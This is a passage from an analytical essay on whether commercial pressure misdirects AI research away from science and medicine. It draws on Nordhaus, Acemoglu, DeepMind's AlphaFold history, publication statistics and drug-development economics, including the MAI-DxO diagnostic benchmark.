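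An AI companion app funded by advertising earns revenue from an extra hour of use even when the user would have enjoyed an hour with friends more. The app's social value is the benefit of using it minus the benefit of whatever the user gave up, so it may be negative.

Frontier laboratories seem especially prone to these errors because they sell similar products to the same customers and replace their models every few months. But the second laboratory may do more good than the example allows. Its arrival would probably force both companies to cut prices, which might let more people afford a tool, and its research may also help other developers. Business stealing is wasteful only if the new product's total benefits, including these, are less than its cost.

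The National Research Council concluded that these errors probably don't outweigh the general tendency to spend too little on research. But that conclusion is about total spending, and an economy that spends too little on research overall can still fund five versions of the same office assistant.

### What an average share can show

The best-known economy-wide estimate of the share innovators capture comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he calculated that they captured about 2.2 per cent of the social value of innovation in American non-farm business between 1948 and 2001.

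Nordhaus worked from national statistics rather than adding up the value of individual inventions. When productivity rises, things cost less to make, and the gain can go to customers as lower prices or to companies as higher profits. By comparing productivity growth with profits, he estimated that innovators at first kept around 7 per cent of the gain. He judged that this extra profit then shrank by about a fifth each year as others caught up, bringing their share over an innovation's lifetime down to 2.2 per cent.

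Nordhaus counted only profit beyond a normal return on investment, so his figure is not the a in the formula, though people often quote it that way. It leaves out revenue that only repaid the cost of research, so the share captured as revenue must have been higher. Productivity also grows for reasons that have little to do with commercial innovators, such as university research, and crediting all of that growth to innovation makes their share look smaller. On the other hand, productivity statistics miss much of the value of longer and healthier lives. The data end in 2001, before smartphones, and don't cover AI directly.

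The bigger limitation of the critics' argument is that 2.2 per cent is an average. A low average share is a good reason to expect too little innovation. If every developer captured 2.2 per cent of the value of its work, a project would have to be worth 45 times its cost before anyone built it, even with no delay. But an equally low share in every field would not by itself cause chips to be used for the wrong work, and Nordhaus's figure does not measure how much the share varies between fields.

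### Measuring the direction of innovation

Differences between fields matter only if profit influences what researchers work on, and history suggests that it does. In one case Acemoglu reviews, the Union Navy's blockade during the American Civil War cut off Britain's supply of Southern cotton. Mills turned to Indian cotton, which their spinning machines could not handle. Inventors responded with a burst of new patents for spinning, but not for weaving, where the market had hardly changed.

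His own model has two competing technologies and a fixed number of scientists, who go wherever they can earn more. It compares the ratio of the two technologies that a market produces with the ratio that would be best for society:

best ratio ÷ market ratio = [(μ₁/μ₂) × (1 + μ₂)/(1 + μ₁) × (1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁)]ᵏ

Each μ is a markup, the amount by which price exceeds the cost of production, and each τ is the harm that a technology does to outsiders. The exponent k is larger when one technology can easily replace the other, or when past work in a field makes the next advance there easier. If both technologies have the same markup and do the same harm, the expression in brackets equals 1 and the market gets the direction right, however high the markups are. This more careful derivation gives the same result as assuming a uniform captured share.

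Acemoglu estimated that in American health care, the markup is 46 per cent for companies that mainly prevent or detect disease and 170 per cent for those that mainly treat it. His estimates imply that the best ratio of treatment to prevention is about 43 per cent of the actual one. He made similar estimates for automation and energy.

| Technologies compared | Source of the distortion | Best ratio as a share of the market's | Loss of welfare |
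| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automation and tools that make workers more productive | Workers' lost earnings | 79–82% | About 1% of consumption |
| Treatment and prevention | Higher markups on treatment | 43–45% | 5–6% of health-care consumption |
| Treatment and prevention | Less health gained per dollar from treatment | About 60% | 17–18% of health-care consumption |
| Fossil-fuel and clean technology | Carbon damage in the United States | 44–57% | 2–3% of consumption |

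If the energy estimate includes carbon damage to the whole world, the best ratio falls to almost zero.

Acemoglu asks readers to treat these numbers with "ample caution", with good reason. The markups come from the accounts of companies that often sell both kinds of product. When he halves the assumed loss to workers, the cost of too much automation drops from 1 per cent of consumption to 0.2 per cent. None of the estimates concerns AI laboratories. Still, the estimates make it plausible that markets can misdirect research on a large scale, which the theory alone could not establish.

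The health-care rows also complicate the complaint that commerce draws AI away from medicine, because by this estimate some medical research already gets too much money. A laboratory that shifted its computing power from office software to expensive late-stage treatments might still be pursuing the highest markup, and might do less good than one that improved a cheap screening test.

Acemoglu thinks that competing firms and scientists are best placed to experiment. He doesn't conclude that governments should choose the projects, and he accepts that they have often failed when they tried to pick winners. But a government that can measure markups and pollution can correct for them without knowing which experiment will work.

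He is more critical of AI, though with less evidence. He argues that the field leans too far towards automation partly because many of its researchers most admire systems that match human performance. If he is right, some of the misdirection comes from researchers' own ambitions and would continue even in a laboratory without shareholders.

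## How laboratories divide computing power and staff between products and science

Managers at a frontier laboratory decide week by week who gets computing time, which tasks researchers train and test models on, which teams can hire, and what the laboratory publishes. Commercial pressure can affect scientific work through any of these decisions.

A laboratory uses its chips to serve finished models to users, train new models and run experiments. Serving tends to come first when chips are short, because customers notice immediately if answers slow down. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, quotes Hassabis as saying that in an era of full commercialisation, "you've also got to balance serving with training". A scientific project with no customers has to compete with both for chips.

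Less obviously, the choice of tests also affects how a laboratory divides its resources. Suppose managers judge a model mainly on programming problems. A team that raises the score by two points can show them progress, while a team that makes the model better at interpreting chemistry experiments may not raise the score at all. Next quarter, the first team will find it easier to get more chips and staff.

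Publishing research helps rivals as well as outside scientists. Hassabis told Albergotti that commercial pressure keeps laboratories from sharing some work as openly as before, which he called "a shame" but understandable.

Google DeepMind is the best-documented case, because it was famous for science before it had a major product to sell.

### What AlphaFold did and what it cost

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that helps determine what the protein does in the body. Finding that shape by experiment could take months or years. In 2018, DeepMind began work on AlphaFold, which predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. DeepMind trained the system on about 170,000 structures that scientists had already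 worked out.

In 2020, AlphaFold 2 dominated CASP, a blind test that compares predicted protein structures with unpublished experimental results. John Moult, the biologist who co-founded the test, said that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem. Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the team, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

DeepMind predicted protein structures in bulk and put them online for free instead of running a service that predicted them on request. Hassabis recalled in an April 2026 interview, in a transcript published by Versolexis, that he worked out this simpler plan on his phone during a meeting. Science knew of about 200 million proteins, and AlphaFold needed about ten seconds for each, so some 64 machines could predict all of them in a year. By July 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for nearly all catalogued proteins, according to Google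 DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), a page it later updated.

The computing used to train AlphaFold2 was cheap, at an estimated $150,000 to $200,000. Anthropic now takes in the higher amount every minute and a half. The estimate comes from a blog post, *How much did it cost to train AlphaFold2?*, which multiplies the price of rented computing by the 50,000 processor-hours that outside researchers needed to train OpenFold, their copy of the system. This roughly agrees with DeepMind's statement that it trained the system for a few weeks on hardware equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics processors, since 100 processors running for three weeks would also use about 50,000 hours.

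This estimate covers one training run and leaves out salaries, failed attempts and the data. Cleo Abram, who conducted the April interview, said that finding a single protein structure by experiment used to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even at $100,000 each, the 170,000 structures that AlphaFold learned from would have cost $17 billion.

AlphaFold was difficult to produce because it needed years of work by unusually able people, not because of the chips it required. A commercial product would therefore be more likely to crowd out a project like this by taking its researchers than its computing time.

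### From proteins to Gemini

Albergotti writes that DeepMind operated for years without pressure to add to Google's profits. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business, and DeepMind soon took on the development of Gemini.

Gemini caught up with its rivals in late 2025 and then fell behind again. Nolan (2026) interviewed three current DeepMind employees and one former one for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Engineers blamed the delays to a major Gemini model on a failure to prioritise programming skills. One said that Google had been preoccupied with protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals moved ahead on coding. Another said that when something underperforms, Google usually responds with a large reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute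 and priorities to try and fix it". A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve at coding and said its teams were working on it.

The reallocation included AlphaFold's leading scientist, Jumper. He and his AlphaFold colleague Jonas Adler moved early in 2026 to "Code Strike", an internal group trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI at coding, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. This is the clearest reported instance of what critics describe, because a scientist with a Nobel Prize for work on proteins was helping Google compete in programming tools. But it is unclear how far Google pushed him into the job, and he may have wanted it.

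In June, Jumper announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic, Reuters reported in Singh's *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Both companies confirmed the move, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, are also going to Anthropic.

Jumper has not publicly explained his decision. Kahn (2026), who had interviewed him many times, doubted in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* that money was the main reason. Kahn thought Jumper would have left only if he saw a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic, whose chief executive had recently said the company would do more in biology. If Kahn is right, Jumper's move may not be a loss to science. The laboratory that attracted him was also the one then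 selling coding tools most successfully.

In July, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team, and DeepMind confirmed that it had moved most of the original authors to other work. Nearly a quarter of its full-time authors on the original papers had left the company. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's AI for Science team, told the newspaper that for nine years the strategy had been to focus on "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal. He said the strategy "has evolved". DeepMind now also builds Gemini-based systems to help scientists across many fields.

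The break-up is weaker evidence of a shift from science to products than it first appears. Some of the researchers went to work on enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, and others joined Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. The published accounts don't include how many went to each, so the number who left science for products is unclear. A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, which was before Google's coding problems became urgent.

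Outside biologists were not alarmed either. "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" asked Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group did some of the groundwork for AlphaFold. The database and prediction server remain available, and Moult doubted that the team's break-up would make AlphaFold less useful, because other people were now doing the same kind of work. He also said that related problems remained unsolved, such as how proteins change shape as they work. DeepMind could have given the same team one of those next, which might have been a better use of its skills than dispersing it, but neither biologist said so.

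Google had little financial reason to repeat AlphaFold. According to Scientific American, Hassabis's decision to give the predictions away reportedly caused friction inside Google, because the work brought prestige but little direct revenue. AlphaFold fits the earlier account of projects that have high social value but return little of it to the developer, although Google's share was low partly by choice, since it could have charged drug companies for access.

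In August, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, while keeping his post at Isomorphic, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the laboratory, told staff that his main focus was delivering the "ambitious Gemini roadmap". Some employees told Nolan that they feared losing independence from Google. The company replied that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy and that Hassabis's new role would let him concentrate on science and long-term strategy.

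Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in science and engineering. Fortune (2026) reported that Dean said the team could make choices outside a listed company that were not purely in its financial interest. Dean had a new venture to promote, but his comment is notable because he had spent 27 years at Google. Alphabet is investing in the venture, so it is not fully independent of the company financially.

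The DeepMind case also doesn't fit the first step of the critics' argument, that laboratories need large amounts of outside capital. DeepMind had a rich parent company and did not have to find investors. It still changed direction when ChatGPT threatened Google's main business, and again when rivals sold better coding tools. A parent company can protect a laboratory from investors for a while, but the parent's own commercial interests can also change the laboratory's direction.

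### What Hassabis said about the change

Hassabis told the Guardian in 2025 that, if it had been up to him, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like ...". In the April 2026 interview, Abram read him the remark and asked what the world had gained and lost when the race began. He said her account of the change was "exactly right" and described the alternative he had wanted.

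In that alternative, scientists would have built general AI slowly, in a collaboration like CERN, the European physics laboratory. This might have taken one or two decades longer. In the meantime, they would have built many specialised systems like AlphaFold, which could have given the public new medicines, materials and energy sources. Instead, Hassabis said, everyone was locked in a "ferocious commercial pressure race".

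He also listed benefits of the race. Progress is faster, and the public can use systems only three to six months behind those inside the laboratories, which gives society time to adjust. Developers also learn about flaws they would never find themselves, because millions of people try the models in unexpected ways.

Hassabis knows better than almost anyone what DeepMind gave up, but he cannot know that the alternative would have worked. AlphaFold had a huge public collection of known protein structures to learn from and a blind test that could show whether it had succeeded. Few problems in medicine have both, and cancer is many diseases with different causes. Hassabis also had a personal stake in how the alternative is judged, since it was his own plan.

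The more general idea that the commercial boom may delay breakthroughs comes from Albergotti. In a part of the January article labelled as his own view, he wrote that the commercial success of generative AI might "delay whatever comes after generative AI". He was writing about advances in AI itself, and made no claim about medicine or physics. Hassabis had told him that laboratories were sharing less research, and that shortages of components such as memory chips were limiting how fast AI could grow. Hassabis had also said that the industry should do more to develop new technologies to tackle climate change.

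But Hassabis also told Fortune that commercial success was vital for continuing to offer the public free resources such as AlphaFold.

### Evidence from other laboratories

Published papers provide one way to compare companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, dating from January 2020 to March 2025. The researchers used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and searched titles and abstracts across the whole collection for words associated with high-risk uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

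Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers covered any of these areas, compared with 6 per cent of the universities'. For medical settings, the table lists 9 company papers and 53 university papers (57 in the text), with credit for each paper split among its authors' institutions. The universities published more overall, so the fairer comparison is about 0.6 per cent of company papers and 1.5 per cent of university papers.

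The gap supports the critics, but universities, which weren't selling chatbots, also gave medicine very little attention by this measure. Company papers on medicine also drew more citations in total than university papers on the subject, 1,239 to 880. Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' priorities partly on commercial incentives and partly on concern about catastrophic risks from future AI, and that concern would not disappear if the companies stopped selling products.

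The study is also a poor measure of scientific work. Its medical search looked for words such as "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", which suit papers about AI in clinics but might not appear in a paper on protein structure. The study also limited all of its university papers and most of its company papers to those with terms such as "language model" or "transformer" in the title or abstract, so it could have left out much specialised scientific AI.

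The same data show that publications fell between 2023 and 2024, especially sharply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues suggest that DeepMind may be withholding work for competitive reasons, and that its shift towards Gemini probably contributed. This agrees with what Hassabis said about secrecy. But the fall in publications doesn't necessarily mean that laboratories are doing less science.

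In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which money and skilled people concentrate on chatbots and alternatives become harder to obtain, so people rely on chatbots even more. They contrast general-purpose chatbots with specialised tools such as AlphaFold and the weather-forecasting system FourCastNet, and question whether putting capital into chatbots first is efficient.

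The cycle is plausible, but Ghosh and colleagues don't measure it. They refer to a decline of specialised systems without counting how many of these systems developers have built or abandoned, or how many researchers have moved. The coding race also suggests that the industry is less stuck on chatbots than they fear. One of Nolan's engineers says Google fell behind because it focused too much on chat. Laboratories changed direction quickly once another product earned more. This supports the idea that they follow revenue, but not that they are trapped in one kind of product.

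### The science teams they have now

The three best-known laboratories have all invested in science. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind still has a large team applying AI to fundamental scientific problems and recently built a Gemini-powered "AI scientist" to assist researchers in different fields. But he found a sense that science was a lower priority than in the years just before ChatGPT. Anthropic launched Claude Science, for biology and drug discovery, in 2026, and its recruits from the AlphaFold team give it unusual expertise. OpenAI announced a group called OpenAI for Science in 2025.

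Names and announcements are weak evidence of how many people or chips a group has. Kahn's word "large", for example, doesn't specify a headcount. An organisation chart also can't neatly separate science from products, because a company can serve science and sell software at the same time, and Claude Science is itself a product.

The laboratories don't publish computing budgets that would show whether products are taking computing power from science, and science could get more computing power even as its share fell. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips and gives science 20 per cent of them, or 2,000. If it later has 200,000 chips and gives science 3 per cent, science gets 6,000, three times as many as before. Critics could still object that some of the other 194,000 chips would do more good in science, but they could no longer say that products had taken chips away from it.

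Even someone with access to the budgets would have to decide what counts as science. A hypothetical laboratory might spend $10 billion on training a general-purpose model, $5 billion on serving it and $100 million on purely scientific projects. If only the scientific projects count, science's share of the total is less than 1 per cent. If the whole training cost also counts because biologists use the model too, the share is 67 per cent. Neither figure is sensible, and any figure in between depends on how the accountant divides the training cost between science and products.

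A record of refused requests for chips and staff would be more informative. If it showed that research groups repeatedly requested them for promising work on disease or energy, and managers gave them to a coding product instead, outsiders could compare the value of the two uses. Headcounts would also help, because a project like AlphaFold can need very little computing power and still fail without the five or ten people who know how to do it.

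## Medicine: what the market pays for and what it leaves out

Medicine is one of the largest markets in the world. Americans alone spend more than $5 trillion a year on health care, and investors have put billions into companies that use AI to design drugs. Medicine is also the critics' favourite example of work that commercial laboratories neglect, but their complaint is usually too broad. Medical work can pay very well or almost nothing, depending on who would buy the result.

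### From biological data to a patient

To develop a new drug, researchers use measurements of genes, proteins or patients to choose a target, usually a protein whose activity they want to change. They then look for a molecule that acts on the target and test it in people. Phase I trials mainly test safety, phase II trials test for signs that the drug works, and phase III trials test it on a large group. AI can help at every stage, but the buyers and obstacles differ from stage to stage.

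| Stage | What AI can do | Who would pay | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Find patterns in genes, proteins and health records | Companies, for data they can keep private | Many useful measurements don't exist, or companies keep them secret |
| Target | Suggest which protein to act on | Drug companies, mainly for diseases with large sales | A target that matters in mice may not matter in people |
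| Molecule | Design compounds and predict how they bind | Drug companies and investors | The body may not absorb or tolerate the compound |
| Trials | Help select patients and doses | Whoever expects to sell the drug | Trials are slow and expensive, and most drugs fail |
| Treatment | Help with diagnosis and records | Insurers, governments, hospitals and patients | Some patients can't pay |

Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, has gone through most of these stages. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how Insilico used AI to choose the protein TNIK as a target and then to design a molecule that blocks it. Getting from the target to a molecule ready for formal safety testing took about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop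 with multimodal AI* gives the usual time as three to five years.

After a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico tested the drug on 71 patients in China, who took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. In the highest-dose group, the amount of air patients could force out of their lungs rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres. This is a good result, because a change of about 80 millilitres is enough to matter to a patient and lung capacity normally declines with this disease. But each group had only about 18 people, and 12 weeks is too short to learn whether the drug helps anyone live longer. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes another 12-week trial, with 60 patients in the United States.

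Results elsewhere have been mixed. An eczema treatment from BenevolentAI, a British company, failed to beat a placebo in 2023. In 2025, Takeda reported success in late-stage trials of zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill whose inventors relied heavily on computer simulation. Claims about speed also need some care. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug discovery, describes an early AI-designed compound whose widely quoted timeline left out the time spent developing the model.

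### Investors will wait for a drug

Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet company that grew out of AlphaFold, has no drug in trials five years after its founding. It has still raised $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The latest $5 billion came in November 2026 from venture capital firms, Alphabet, a British government fund and others. This is strong evidence that private investors will pay for slow medical research.

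Isomorphic Labs works mostly on the molecule stage of drug development. In February, it announced that its design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how small molecules fit proteins. The system also estimates how tightly a compound will bind, so chemists can make and test fewer compounds.

Isomorphic Labs' better predictions haven't yet led to clinical trials. AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026) reports that the company aims to start its first trials by the end of 2026, a year later than it had planned. Isomorphic is one of the best-funded AI companies in medicine, but it still needs a partner's data. Under its agreement with the drug company MSD, Isomorphic designs molecules for a type of cancer, while MSD supplies its own data and handles development and sales. MSD pays Isomorphic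 at the start and will pay more if the work succeeds.

Isomorphic Labs (2026) says its programmes are in cancer and immune disease. Both cause great suffering and have patients in rich countries whose insurers pay high prices. The same design system could presumably help find a drug for sleeping sickness, but an investor hoping to recoup a share of $7.7 billion would have little reason to ask for one.

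### Doctors and patients as customers

AI that writes clinical notes earns money much sooner than a drug does. The software listens to a consultation and drafts the record, which the doctor corrects and signs. A hospital can see within weeks whether it saves time, and doctors' time is expensive. Microsoft agreed in 2021 to pay $19.7 billion for Nuance, whose speech software many hospitals already used. How much patients gain depends on how the saved time is used. In Schneier and Sanders's example, a doctor's managers could give her more patients.

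Microsoft also offers the public Copilot Health. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* says the company is building a health model with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, and expects it to improve the product. Such an assistant might be most valuable to people who struggle to see a doctor. They may also be the least able to pay for it, although companies can give away a basic version, as they do with chatbots.

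Microsoft's most ambitious medical system is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a diagnostic tool. Microsoft AI announced the tool's latest results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), alongside a paper in *Science*. In most earlier tests, an AI model received all the facts of a case and had to give the answer, but MAI-DxO has to request the facts, as a doctor would.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) evaluates doctors and AI systems on 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The examinee sees two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests, and commits to one diagnosis. A separate AI model has the full case file and reveals only what the examinee asks for. If the examinee orders a test the real patient never had, the model makes up a plausible result, because replying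 "not available" would hint that the examinee was on the wrong track. Another model grades the diagnosis on a five-point scale, and an answer counts as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis. The researchers also add up the cost, at $300 for each visit plus a listed price for each test.

MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper tests, and a fifth checks the group's reasoning for errors. The Chinese news site DoNews (2026) recounts a case from the *Science* paper in which a patient kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disorders and missed the cause. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the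 patient's earlier stomach surgery and lack of fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and diagnosed scurvy.

The system got 83 per cent of the journal cases right. Generalist doctors scored 22 per cent from memory and 36 per cent with textbooks and internet searches, according to iNews24, a South Korean news site (2026). On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and doctors 47 per cent.

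The 2025 version of the study tested OpenAI's o3 model with and without the five-doctor arrangement. On its own, o3 diagnosed 78.6 per cent of cases correctly, at an average cost of $7,850. Inside MAI-DxO, it diagnosed 79.9 per cent correctly, at $2,397. So o3, a general-purpose commercial model, accounted for nearly all of the accuracy, and Microsoft's addition mostly stopped it from ordering unnecessary tests. The arrangement improved the accuracy of other models more, by 11 percentage points on average.

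These scores, though remarkable, don't establish that the system would make patients healthier, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. Microsoft compared its system with generalists, but in a real hospital specialists would usually handle cases this hard. Every journal case also has an interesting answer, but many people who see a doctor have nothing seriously wrong. Researchers writing in *Nature Medicine* consider current tests inadequate for judging such systems before hospitals use them, according to GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026). Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

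It is also unclear who would pay for cheaper diagnosis. Doctors in the 2025 study spent an average of $2,963 per case, about $570 more than MAI-DxO. An insurer would welcome that saving, but a hospital that charges for each test would lose the income.

### How long trials discourage investment

Companies can invest heavily in medicine and still choose the wrong projects within it. The best evidence comes from *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015), which examines whether companies avoid cancer drugs that need long trials.

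This is hard to study because nobody can observe the drugs that companies never developed. Budish and colleagues worked around this by using patients' survival times. A trial usually has to show that a new cancer drug helps patients live longer, so it takes longer if most patients would survive for years anyway. A company paid for a 3-year trial of a treatment for advanced prostate cancer, while the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for prostate cancer that had not spread.

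Patent terms further weaken the incentive to develop drugs that need long trials. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies typically file before trials begin. A 3-year trial would leave up to 17 years of protected sales, while an 18-year trial would leave up to 2. US law restores some of the time lost in trials, up to five years.

The researchers counted the cancer trials in a US registry from 1973 to 2011 and matched them with survival records for 201 groups of patients, each with a particular type and stage of cancer.

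| Patients in the trials | Five-year survival | Number of trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer that has returned | Poor, but not recorded | 17,679 |
| Cancer that has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer that has not spread | About 70% | 6,083 |
| People without cancer (prevention) | Not applicable | About 500 |

Across the 201 groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 9 per cent fewer trials. The pattern remained after adjusting for the number of patients.

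The researchers tested whether early cancers have fewer trials because there are fewer promising ideas for drugs to treat them. They looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, blood cancers for which regulators often accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for survival. Doctors can count blood cells within months instead of waiting years to see who dies. If a shortage of ideas explained the pattern, blood cancers with high survival rates should also have had fewer trials, but they did not. Among cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials, which makes it less likely that blood cancers are just easier to study.

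A sensible government would also prefer quick projects to slow ones, other things being equal, so Budish and colleagues compared public and private trials. For each 10-point rise in the survival rate, publicly funded trials fell by about 9 per cent and privately funded trials by about 13 per cent. Essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor were public. The registry did not list a sponsor for about half of all trials, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

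The researchers then estimated the losses from the delays. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers that started with similar survival rates. If the others had kept pace, US patients diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life, or roughly one year each. At $100,000 per year of life, that is worth $89 billion, with a statistical range of $7 billion to $172 billion. Commercial incentives do not account for the whole loss, because quicker trials would also have helped publicly funded researchers.

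The study can't separate the effect of patents from that of impatient managers. For the argument about AI, the cause of the distortion matters less than the fact that it exists in a rich market with patents, insurers and desperate customers. An AI laboratory that sold to the drug industry would be selling to companies that already prefer to develop drugs for late-stage cancer over early-stage cancer.

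### Where the revenue is missing

Five kinds of medical work have particularly weak markets, for different reasons.

Hospitals try to save the best new antibiotics for infections that nothing else will cure, because bacteria become resistant to drugs they are often exposed to. Suppose 10,000 people a year need such an antibiotic and each course costs $5,000. The developer takes in $50 million a year, while a cancer drug at $150,000 a patient would earn $1.5 billion from the same number of people. Everyone else benefits from having the antibiotic available in case they need it, but they don't pay for that unless a government does so on their behalf, for example through a subscription. Achaogen, an American company, won approval for an antibiotic called plazomicin in 2018 and went bankrupt the following year. A better way to find antibiotics would not have fixed Achaogen's sales, though AI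 can already help with the search. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes how researchers trained a model to predict which compounds kill bacteria and used it to identify one called halicin.

Diseases of poor countries attract little drug research because the patients can't pay much, which is also why seed companies neglect poor farmers' pests. If a pill is worth $10,000 in better health to each of a million people who can pay only $5 each, the developer receives $5 million for $10 billion of benefit. Companies sometimes help anyway. Sanofi worked with the nonprofit Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative on fexinidazole, a pill for sleeping sickness that European regulators endorsed in 2018. But somebody usually has to donate money or, as with some vaccines, promise to buy the product.

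The benefits of prevention take years to arrive, and the buyer may not receive them. An insurer that pays $1,000 today to prevent a cancer in 20 years will probably have lost the customer by then. Prevention trials also have to be very large. If 1 per cent of people would develop a disease within five years and a drug prevents a third of those cases, treating 10,000 people prevents only about 33 cases in that time. Budish and colleagues found that all six drugs US regulators had approved to prevent cancer had relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

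A drug whose patent has expired may have new uses that no company wants to test. If a $50 million trial showed that a cheap blood-pressure pill slows dementia, every manufacturer could sell more of the pill, but the one that paid for the trial would be $50 million worse off than its rivals. A company can sometimes patent the new use, but doctors can still prescribe the cheap version. In 2020, a publicly funded British trial found that dexamethasone, a decades-old steroid, prevented about a third of deaths among Covid patients on ventilators. AI seems well suited to suggesting such uses because it can search records of thousands of existing drugs whose side effects doctors already know, but someone still has to pay for trials to test the suggestions.

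Shared data have the same problem as unpatented drugs, because the company that pays also helps its rivals. Suppose a dataset costs $50 million and would save each of 20 drug companies $10 million. The industry as a whole would gain $150 million, but any company that paid alone would lose $40 million. The companies could split the bill, but each would do better if the others paid. The OpenAI Foundation is spending more than $125 million on shared data. *Public Data for Health* (2026), by two of its staff members, Mahajan and Trefethen, gives examples of what is missing, such as open data on how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules, and the records of failed drugs. A company's regulatory file can contain animal safety results, manufacturing details and letters from the regulator, but only a small fraction of this appears in published papers. A rival could save years by reading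 the file, so the company has little reason to publish it.

### Would more AI effort produce more medicine?

The critics' argument implies that society would gain a lot if laboratories moved chips and researchers from office software to medicine. That depends on which stage of drug development holds medicine back. Mahajan and Trefethen put the failure rate of drug candidates in trials at 90 per cent. Suppose each candidate costs $20 million to find and an average of $100 million to test. With one success in ten, each approved drug costs $1.2 billion. If AI made discovery free, the cost would fall only to $1 billion. If AI instead raised the success rate to two in ten, the cost would halve to $600 million, even if each candidate still cost $20 million to find. The dollar figures are invented, but they illustrate why finding many more molecules could do less good than a modest improvement in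 choosing between them.

Rentosertib illustrates the limit on how much AI can speed up drug development. Its developers saved one and a half to three and a half years before the safety tests, which is valuable to people with a fatal disease, but the drug then had to go through trials like any other. Devoting ten times as many chips to lung disease would not shorten a 12-week treatment period, and testing the extra molecules would take more patients, clinics and money.

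A shortage of data is a second limit. Mahajan and Trefethen contrast medicine with parts of mathematics, where AI has recently produced new knowledge because people can verify a result without collecting new data. They expect many of the remaining medical breakthroughs to need more observations as well as better models. They give out grants for data, which may incline them to this view, but AlphaFold supports it, since it was trained on the results of decades of experiments by other scientists.

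Still, there is a reasonable case for moving some AI effort. Predicting how the body will handle a molecule is partly a computing problem, and better predictions would raise the share of drugs that succeed in trials. AI might also find new surrogate endpoints by searching old patient records for early signs of recovery. The blood-cancer evidence suggests that such endpoints could be worth more than any single drug, because quicker trials attracted more research and patients then lived longer. Similarly, the Framingham Heart Study, a US government project that followed people for decades, identified high blood pressure and cholesterol as major risks for heart disease, which let companies test heart drugs by measuring those instead of waiting for heart attacks. But this work can be slow, as it was in Framingham, because researchers have to follow patients long enough to know that the early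 measurement predicts their health.

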